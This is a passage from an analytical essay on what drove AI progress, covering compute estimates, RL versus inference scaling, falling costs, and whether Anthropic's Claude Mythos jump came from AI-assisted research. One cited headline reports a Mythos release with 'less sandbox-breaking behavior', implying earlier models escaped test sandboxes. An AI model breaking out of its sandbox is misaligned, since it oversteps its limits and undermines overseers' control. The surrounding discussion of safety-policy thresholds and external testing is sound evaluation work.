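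Other estimates are much lower. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its database of large models. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* gives it ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, which would be about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how each figure would change the result if the rest of the equation stayed the same.

| GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Compute's contribution to the rise in log-odds | Share of the rise |
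|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ (the study) | 5,000× | 2.9 | 115% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁶ (ten times GPT-4) | 260× | 1.9 | 75% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI) | 80× | 1.5 | 60% |

Compute still accounts for most of the improvement in each row, but the lower estimates leave a lot of room for other factors. One weakness of Epoch's figure is that Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores when a company doesn't disclose enough. Using such estimates to show that compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular. They were also off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute.

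Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 doubtful models and report that compute remained the dominant cause of frontier progress. With those models removed, the best model in the last period is DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%. Their table lists compute's contribution as 1.5, but its numbers are inconsistent. The four contributions add up to 1.2, the listed total is 2.5, and the two models' scores imply a rise of 1.8. Compute's share could therefore be 125%, 60% or 82%, depending on which total is used.

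DeepSeek V3's compute also looks too high. The study's estimate is 10^25.8 FLOP, yet the model isn't on Epoch's list of those above 10²⁵. The study probably counted all 671 billion parameters, since that calculation matches its figure, but DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion for each token. Using 37 billion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and lowers compute's share of the improvement over Llama 2 to roughly a quarter. One unusually efficient model can't settle the question, but the check is much less reassuring than it first appears.

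### A better model from a smaller training run

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about half a year after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that it had probably used less training compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI publication Transformer.

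GPT-5 was part of a longer period in which the training compute of the best models grew slowly. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year over the same period, or more than 50-fold in total, but the largest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its competitors.

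Larger pretraining runs still worked. tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, to estimate how benchmark scores vary with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this estimate predicted. OpenAI's difficulty was that other ways of improving a model had become much cheaper. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

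In a rough illustration, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train (post-training is everything after pretraining, including RL). Tripling pretraining would then add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add only $4 million. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance, so $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match GPT-4.5.

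OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't because it lacked time, compute for experiments and enough good post-training data, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

GPT-5 is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that each advance needs a larger training run. But a larger run with the same methods would probably have produced a better model, so GPT-5 isn't evidence that compute had stopped mattering.

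### What made up for the missing compute

RL and inference compute are the most likely explanations. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 without them, which fits this explanation. Reasoning may not account for the full 8-point difference, because companies moved their best researchers and much of their compute to reasoning models, and other models might have improved faster otherwise. The comparison also can't separate the effect of RL training from that of longer answers.

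Better pretraining data probably contributed less, at least at OpenAI, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses on unseen text. Post-training data may matter more. RL needs environments, and Epoch AI names the supply of good ones as one of the limits on how fast RL could grow.

The 809-model study can't settle what drove progress after 2024. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on inference compute. When they included these models, they found that frontier progress depended less on training compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

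### Whether larger training runs returned in 2026

Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary, because scaling up post-training takes little extra compute only while post-training is a small part of the total. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch cites, it matches pretraining in eight months. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

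OpenAI acquired enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, though OpenAI uses part of this to serve customers. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since February 2026, as we would expect from larger pretraining runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is widely thought to be unusually large.

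Direct evidence is scarce because companies keep their training compute secret. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Extrapolating from earlier trends, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Companies have probably returned to larger runs, but there seems to be no reliable public estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch's prediction about GPT-6 remains unconfirmed.

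### Compute as an input to the other factors

Comparisons of training compute usually count only the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much compute AI companies use for other work. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of training the models these companies released, based on the compute used and the price of renting chips. They also included an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

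| Company | R&D compute spending over about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released, and other research. These shares are rough, and they measure spending instead of operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

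A study like the one by Mertens and colleagues attributes the benefits of this spending to factors other than compute. If a company runs a thousand experiments and finds a better recipe, the improvement appears in the company effect, the period effect or the remainder. For example, GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI puts OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The extra compute was probably used for many of the experiments behind GPT-5's new post-training methods, but someone who looked only at the final runs would conclude that it contributed nothing.

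Synthetic data and distillation hide compute in the same way. The study doesn't count the compute used to generate the synthetic text in the training data of Microsoft's Phi models. This omission may explain part of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage.

It also affects the study's evidence on small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The study's figure for Minitron, 10^21.4 FLOP, appears to cover only the imitation training. A developer that already has the larger model does save compute this way, but one starting from nothing would have to train the larger model first.

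For these reasons, the study may underestimate how much progress depends on compute. It may also overestimate it, because the companies with the most chips tend to have the most researchers and the best data, and the study may credit compute with some of the effect of those advantages. Company effects correct for this only to the extent that the advantages stay constant.

A company can also benefit from experiments that a competitor paid for. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier could copy what works and spend more of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this idea, since it spends the highest share on final runs of the three companies and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. If copying does save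 followers much of the compute needed for experiments, their models will look efficient in the data partly because other companies used their compute to make the discoveries.

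## Reasoning models: better training or more computation per answer?

The reasoning models that Mertens and colleagues left out were produced by RL, which can raise a model's score in two ways. The model may learn to give better answers of the same length, or to make good use of a much longer chain of reasoning.

A company pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can get the same improvement either by spending $90 million more on training or by raising the cost of each answer from 1 cent to 3 cents. Beyond 4.5 billion answers, longer reasoning costs more. Having more users lowers the training cost per answer, but not the inference cost. If most recent gains came from longer reasoning, further progress could make AI too expensive to use.

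### How Ord divided one model's gain

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to measure the split. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He assumed that Anthropic had built the newer model by adding RL to the older one.

Two Epoch AI researchers had already estimated that about half the gain came from RL itself and half from longer reasoning. They compared the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off. Even then, the newer model wrote out about twice as much working, so their estimate of RL's share includes some of the benefit of extra length.

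Ord corrected for answer length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, so he used this line to estimate its score at the older model's answer length. The difference between this estimate and the older model's actual score is the gain from better training, and the rest of the improvement came with longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain with longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
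|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice mathematics contest) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH level 5 and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. If Anthropic also improved the underlying model in other ways, RL's contribution at the same length would be even smaller than it appears in the table. However, this is one pair of models from one company, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first reasoning model.

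The shares also depend on which factor is counted first. Ord counted RL first. His data don't include the older model's score with 30 times as many tokens, and without RL the model might have wasted most of them. If the extra tokens would not have raised its score on MATH level 5, counting longer reasoning first would credit RL with all 34 points. The Shapley value would then give RL 20 points and longer reasoning 14.

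Ord's order is still the right one for estimating running costs, because a user who wants all 34 points has to pay for the extra tokens, whichever factor is credited with the gain.

### The estimate that 10,000 times more RL is worth 100 times more inference

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examines what happens when companies do more RL. It starts from two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Both show scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, each over a roughly hundredfold range.

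A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord judged the RL line to be half as steep, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. Multiplying RL compute by *k* therefore raises the score about as much as multiplying inference compute by √*k*. On this basis, Ord estimated that 10,000 times more RL compute produces the same gain as 100 times more inference compute.

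The estimate is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. At exactly 33 points for each hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more RL compute, not 10,000. A later OpenAI chart supports Ord's figure better. On that chart, which covers the training of o1 and its successor o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold.

Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same scores. This is close to the 3.2-fold saving his rule predicts. GPT-5 also needed about a third as many tokens as o3. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord inferred the increase from the pattern, so this comparison can't confirm the rule.

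RL improved models for little additional compute, despite its poor returns, because companies had started with so little of it. Under Ord's rule, each tenfold increase in the table improves performance about as much as tripling the number of tokens per answer.

| RL compute compared with pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
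| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1× |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8× |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5× |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2× |

A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row by July 2025. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which further gains would take a lot of compute.

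Ord also estimated how much RL would match a new generation of GPT, which used to mean 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that such an increase is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference compute, which by his rule would take a million times more RL. At Grok 4's scale, this would require five new data centres for every chip in xAI's data centre, and five years of the world's electricity.

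Ord concluded that extra training compute would help less than it used to and that companies would have to rely on longer reasoning, which they pay for with every answer. This is part of why he expects progress to slow from 2027. His conclusion also depends on his view that gains from larger pretraining runs had stalled, but companies have probably returned to larger runs since.

### Whether RL scales so poorly

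Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that many gains from RL require longer outputs but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The evidence for that figure is a few points on OpenAI's charts, and the slope may depend on details that outsiders can't see. The charts also reflect OpenAI's early methods, from when RL was such a small part of training costs that the company had little reason to use it efficiently.

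Better RL methods could make the line steeper. Epoch AI points to an experiment in which one RL method improved scores more than twice as fast, per tenfold increase in compute, as another widely used method. If OpenAI's slope doubled, scaling RL compute would raise scores as fast as scaling inference compute, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100. But the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the advantage may not hold at their scale.

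The slope also depends on the RL environments, because a model that gets ten times as much RL on the same tasks will eventually learn little from repeating them.

Ord noted that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. One reader of the analysis objected that this disadvantage, if constant, shifts the line on the chart but doesn't make it less steep. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training continues.

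That could happen because models write longer answers as they learn. Ord replied that in DeepSeek-R1's training, the average answer grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps, which would halve the slope. The reader suggested that developers could avoid some of this loss by controlling answer length.

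The reader guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, rather than Ord's figure of a million times more. That is still a poor return, but a company could afford to scale RL much further than if Ord's figure were right.

Another reader argued that RL raises the best score a model can reach, however long it reasons. On this view, GPT-4 could not match GPT-5 even with unlimited time to work on a problem. Ord's rule implies that a version of Grok 4 with one ten-thousandth of the RL should match the finished model if it gets 100 times as much inference compute, which the reader doubted. The rule probably fails in such cases, because Ord derived it from the middle of the curve, where more reasoning still helps.

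Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful and said this was his point, because companies then have to pay for both the RL and the longer reasoning. He and the reader mainly disagreed about whether customers would pay. The reader expected longer tasks to be worth more to customers. Ord answered that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI and would not pay $1,000, though he thought businesses might pay much more for work such as coding.

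### Larger tasks or more reasoning about the same task

The cost of running a model can rise because it uses more compute for the same work or because it does more work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that only the first is a reason to worry that AI will become unaffordable. Suppose a model completes a one-hour task for $3 and a ten-hour task for $30, while a person charges $100 an hour. The longer task costs ten times as much, but the model costs 3% as much as the person for both tasks.

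If instead the model's cost on the one-hour task rises from $3 to $30, AI loses part of its price advantage. Companies can't repeat such an increase for long before a person becomes cheaper. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. His charts of this expected pattern use made-up data, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence.

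Ord replied with METR's data on how models' time horizons grow with the budget per task. He found that newer OpenAI models were cheaper than older ones at some task lengths and more expensive at others. Even at each model's best-value point, the cost per hour of human work could rise from one model to the next.

Greenblatt answered that METR produced these curves by cutting attempts off early. A model that paces its work to finish its program near the end of a large budget will look useless at half that budget, even if it could have written a version for less money. Ord accepted that the curves don't show the best result a model could achieve at each price.

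Later evidence supports Greenblatt's view. In January 2026, Wiblin suggested that longer reasoning might account for more than half of the gains through 2025, and that AI was on course to cost more than human labour. He partly withdrew this view in July, citing a Redwood Research analysis of METR's data. In that analysis, models completed tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, and the percentage did not rise as the tasks got longer.

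Chains of reasoning had grown hundreds or thousands of times longer over several years, mostly because people were giving models bigger tasks. Models also wrote more for the same task, but each token cost somewhat less than before. Wiblin concluded that inference costs are unlikely to hold AI back much in the next few years, though he noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark.

The 3% figure covers only the compute for successful attempts. A company would also have to pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results. Even so, costs could be several times higher and AI would still be cheaper for such tasks.

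Longer reasoning could still have contributed to the gains even though the percentage held steady. If tokens halve in price and a model uses twice as many for the same task, the cost stays the same but the model reasons for twice as long. So the analysis is good evidence that AI remained affordable, but weaker evidence about whether training or inference produced the gains.

### What the same ability costs a year later

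A new ability that is expensive at first may soon become cheap. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost would be reversed in about one and a half to two years. Developers lower costs by distilling large models into smaller ones, teaching models to reason more concisely and running them on better chips.

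In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost of that score fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate such savings, because distilled models do especially well on them and tend to be less reliable elsewhere.

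*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to run each model on a benchmark, then estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed score fell from April 2024 to November 2025. The table covers models that offered the best value when they appeared. The last column shows how fast scores improved at a fixed cost, compared with the ordinary trend.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost for a fixed score | 90% interval | Improvement at fixed cost, as a share of the ordinary trend |
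|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 52% |
| AIME practice problems | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 81% |

About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond therefore coincided with higher spending, compared with much less of the progress on the other two benchmarks. The coding result is based on only 13 data points, and its interval is so wide that costs might not have fallen. The GPQA result also depends on which models are included, since adjusting for cost did not change the trend among the seven models that set new records.

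Ord had found the opposite, with longer reasoning contributing most on AIME problems and least on GPQA Diamond. Both results can be right. Gundlach and colleagues' equations also show that extra spending at a given time raised AIME scores more than GPQA scores. But AIME scores at a fixed price rose so quickly that higher spending explains little of the trend. Long reasoning seems to have provided much of the first jump, and later models reached similar scores more cheaply.

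However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

They also tried to separate the causes of falling prices. Prices for open models are the best guide to technical progress because many companies can sell access to them, and this competition limits profit margins. After accounting for cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed a roughly threefold yearly fall in cost to better algorithms, a category that included better data.

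More recent evidence suggests a slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores to estimate how fast prices fell after adjusting for quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%, compared with 80% to 90% for a five- to tenfold fall. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of models. Gundlach and colleagues' main results cover only the models that offered the best value, and their estimates for all models were lower.

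Zhu's estimate depends heavily on the benchmarks. When he excluded six reference points that models might have seen in training, the ranking of models hardly changed, but most of the decline disappeared under two of his methods. He could not establish that quality-adjusted prices per completed task had fallen at all. They may still have fallen, but this result makes a rapid fall much less certain than Epoch AI's estimate suggests.

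The price American businesses pay per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). Some of this fall may come from businesses choosing cheaper models, because the share of usage going to frontier models also dropped, from 53% in early August to 45% in September. The price per token also doesn't show whether businesses used more tokens for each task.

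### Whether reasoning models caused the 2024 acceleration

Reasoning models are the best recent candidate for a single advance that pushed AI progress above its trend. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew about 90% faster after April 2024, up from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's time horizon also began growing about 40% faster in October 2024.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. That date fits the change in time horizons, but the change in ECI seems to have started five months earlier.

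The early date may result from the way researchers usually date a change, which is to fit two straight lines that meet at a bend. Suppose that scores were rising 8 points a year until September 2024, when reasoning models produced an immediate jump of 3 points, followed by growth of 15 points a year. The second line starts 3 points higher and is 7 points a year steeper, so the two lines meet 3/7 of a year earlier, in April. The early date is therefore compatible with a change that began in September.

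But the scores may have started rising faster before any reasoning model appeared. The table shows some of the models that set records on Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | No | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | No | 132.3 | 125.2 to 134.0 |
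| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 136.4 | 130.8 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Yes | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

The best score rose by less than 1 point in the year after GPT-4 and then by almost 6 points in three months, without reasoning models. Better data or other training methods might have caused this rise, but the intervals overlap so much that it could also be measurement error.

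Models without reasoning improved more slowly. GPT-4.5 scored 137.2 in February 2025, 11.4 points more than GPT-4 almost two years earlier, a gain of about 6 points a year. By then, o1 was already 5 points ahead. This favours reasoning as the main cause, although companies had also moved researchers and compute away from other models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the explanation more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier scores and checking how well each predicted later ones. It did this for ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Across the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

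WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so models may have less chance to use their new skills. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

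The older trend of 8 points a year is also uncertain because it is partly based on ECI scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI advises treating with caution. If the estimate is too low, the acceleration was smaller than it looks.

Other single causes fit the timing less well. Training compute for the best models grew slowly in this period, so larger training runs are unlikely to be the cause. AI help with research is also an unlikely cause, since Wiblin dates the arrival of highly capable coding agents to late 2025.

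Crediting reasoning models doesn't settle Ord's question, because companies increased RL and inference compute at the same time. Time horizons have grown much more slowly for models working without written reasoning, though these were measured on different tasks. This suggests much of the faster growth since 2024 depended on written reasoning, as Ord believed. But RL may have taught models to do things in writing that they couldn't have done before, however long they reasoned.

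The acceleration may also be temporary if it came from increasing RL from a very small base. The best score on Epoch AI's index has kept rising steadily and has not yet shown the slowdown that Ord expects. But he allowed for another 10- to 100-fold increase in RL, so steady progress through 2026 doesn't contradict him.

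## The Claude Mythos jump: a larger model or AI-assisted research?

In April 2026, Anthropic reported another apparent break in the trend. Its best models had improved along a nearly straight line for two years on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Claude Mythos Preview scored well above that line. Wiblin describes this as six months of progress in three months, and thinks progress returned to its former rate with the next model.

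The jump might have meant that Claude had begun to speed up the research behind its own new versions. Progress could then keep accelerating, because each better model would help build the next. Or Anthropic might simply have trained a much larger model, which would raise scores only once. Later releases make the jump look more like a one-time gain, although METR's October assessment of Anthropic points to a more lasting acceleration.

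### How large the jump was

Anthropic introduced its index in the Mythos Preview system card, the report on abilities and risks that it publishes with a model. The index applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks and models link the internal and public results, so Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

To test for acceleration, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its record-setting models before a chosen release and another to those after it. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which of three releases was the dividing point.

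*Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about the jump, gives the slopes behind these figures. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The title comes from this second increase, because two months at 4.3 times the usual pace is 8.6 months of progress. But Mythos Preview is the only model after that break, so the slope depends almost entirely on one score.

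Mythos Preview's distance above the old line is easier to interpret. Anthropic puts the model 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year, according to a passage from the Opus 4.7 system card quoted by a commenter on the post. That puts it about five months ahead of the line (5.8 / 13.6 × 12).

The error bars are wide because few of Anthropic's benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic warns that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could change the score. The company might also have improved its models most on the tests it uses internally. Naam tried to convert the result to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive jump, but *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that at least one older model's score in his chart doesn't match the public one.

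### Three possible causes

Wiblin favours the larger-model explanation. He thinks Anthropic trained Mythos from scratch and repeats a rumour that it has about five times as many parameters as the previous Opus models. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, lists the parameter count, architecture and training methods of Mythos 5, the next model in the series, as undisclosed.

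The rumoured size would be enough to explain the jump. If the larger model used five times as much training compute as the trend would have provided, the formula in the first section gives a gain of 7 months of progress if software improves threefold a year and 5 months if it improves tenfold. If Anthropic also trained the model on five times as much text, the compute would be 25 times the trend and the expected gain 10 to 14 months. The rumour is too vague to allow a more precise test.

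Mythos Preview may not have been unusually large for the industry. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses an estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about on the longer-term trend for the largest training runs. Anthropic could still have moved above its own trend by catching up with the industry's.

After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic instead concluded that human research had produced the gains it could identify, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It gave external reviewers more detail but doesn't describe the advance publicly, so readers can't check this conclusion. A discovery by human researchers could have made a larger training run worthwhile or raised the scores on its own.

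Anthropic had other reasons to doubt that AI research assistance caused the jump. Any such assistance would have come from earlier, weaker models, since Mythos Preview couldn't have contributed much to its own development. In the first weeks of internal use, employees credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought. Some apparent discoveries turned out to be the model reliably carrying out an approach that a person had specified.

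### What the next models showed

If a larger model or a human discovery caused the jump, scores should step up once and then rise at the old rate. Wiblin expects another such step every year or two, when a company has enough new chips to train its largest model yet. If AI-assisted research caused the jump, scores should keep rising faster than before, and if the gains compound, each new model should move further from the old trend.

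Opus 4.7, the first release after the jump, was only 1 point above the old trend. This is uninformative because the model came out nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon to benefit much from it.

Mythos 5 followed in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. The table compares their reported gains with what each growth rate would have produced between the release dates. The 1.5-fold row is an example of a modest speed-up.

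| Growth rate | Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 (63 days) | Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 (84 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate, 15.5 points a year | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 times the old rate | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 67.4 points a year (4.3 times) | 11.6 | 15.5 |
| Reported gain | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Both gains were slightly below the old rate. Anthropic argued in June that compounding gains should have put Mythos 5 further from the trend than Mythos Preview, but it was no further away. By September the company had more models to compare, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the jump was probably "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

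This is good evidence against a fourfold acceleration, but much weaker evidence against a small one. Mythos 5's 95% interval in June ran from 157.3 to 165.4, while speeding up the old rate by 1.5 times would add only about a point over two months. Anthropic also recalculates every score when it adds data. It revised Mythos 5's score from 161.3 in June to 159.5 in September, a change almost as large as the gains in the table.

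The return to the old rate also doesn't show whether the larger model or the human discovery caused the jump, since we would expect that return in either case.

### METR's conflicting result

METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is harder to reconcile with a one-time event.

A jump in the middle of a year can make progress look faster over the whole year. Adding 5.8 points to a year that would otherwise have a 13.6-point gain raises the average growth by a factor of 1.4. If we instead fit a straight line to evenly spaced scores with the jump halfway through, the line is 1.6 times as steep as the old trend. The Mythos jump alone could therefore produce an acceleration within METR's interval, but not one as large as its central estimate of 1.9.

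METR also had evidence that isn't public. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR's estimate refers to an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 4. The public scores through September stop at Mythos 5.1, so they wouldn't show any further acceleration in newer models.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI has accelerated research enough to cross a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Under the policy, AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" if it doubles the pace of progress. On September 22, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers the next release in the Mythos series, which METR and the UK AI Security Institute tested beforehand. Anthropic again decided the model hadn't crossed the threshold. thezvi objects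 that Anthropic can't be confident of this when METR had just estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, possibly as high as 3.

However, the 1.9 figure includes all causes. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of the excess, as METR tentatively estimated, it multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Applying the same share across METR's interval gives a range from 1.4 to 2.4. Anthropic is therefore probably right that AI hasn't doubled its pace, but thezvi is right that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence.

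Anthropic became less sure during the year. In the September 1 card, it repeats an August assessment that it was seeing early signs of potential acceleration and would have trouble measuring any very recent change. It also believes that its use of AI has been a key factor in keeping up the current rate of progress, so AI may have contributed even if the trend is steady.

### How much of the research AI does

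The best-known measure is the share of code that Claude writes. Wiblin reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote 80% of the code merged into the company's software by mid-2026, and each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude succeeded on about 75% of the harder, open-ended programming tasks, up from 10% nine months before. Anthropic made all these measurements itself. They show a large change in how its engineers work, but research output hasn't necessarily grown as much as code output.

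Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It picked cases in which a researcher had taken a direction they later considered wrong, and asked Mythos to suggest a direction. AI models judged Mythos's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, but only 20% of the time in cases where the researcher had chosen well. The first set included only researchers' mistakes, which are much easier to improve on.

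In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, so its accuracy depends on how well Claude can judge its own role.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI's claim is also based on its own measurements, and in October its agents still failed at about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour research tasks.

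More independent tests give mixed results. In one that Anthropic describes, an outside partner gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need at least several days.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they fit a wider pattern in which AI is much better at carrying out research than at interpreting the results.

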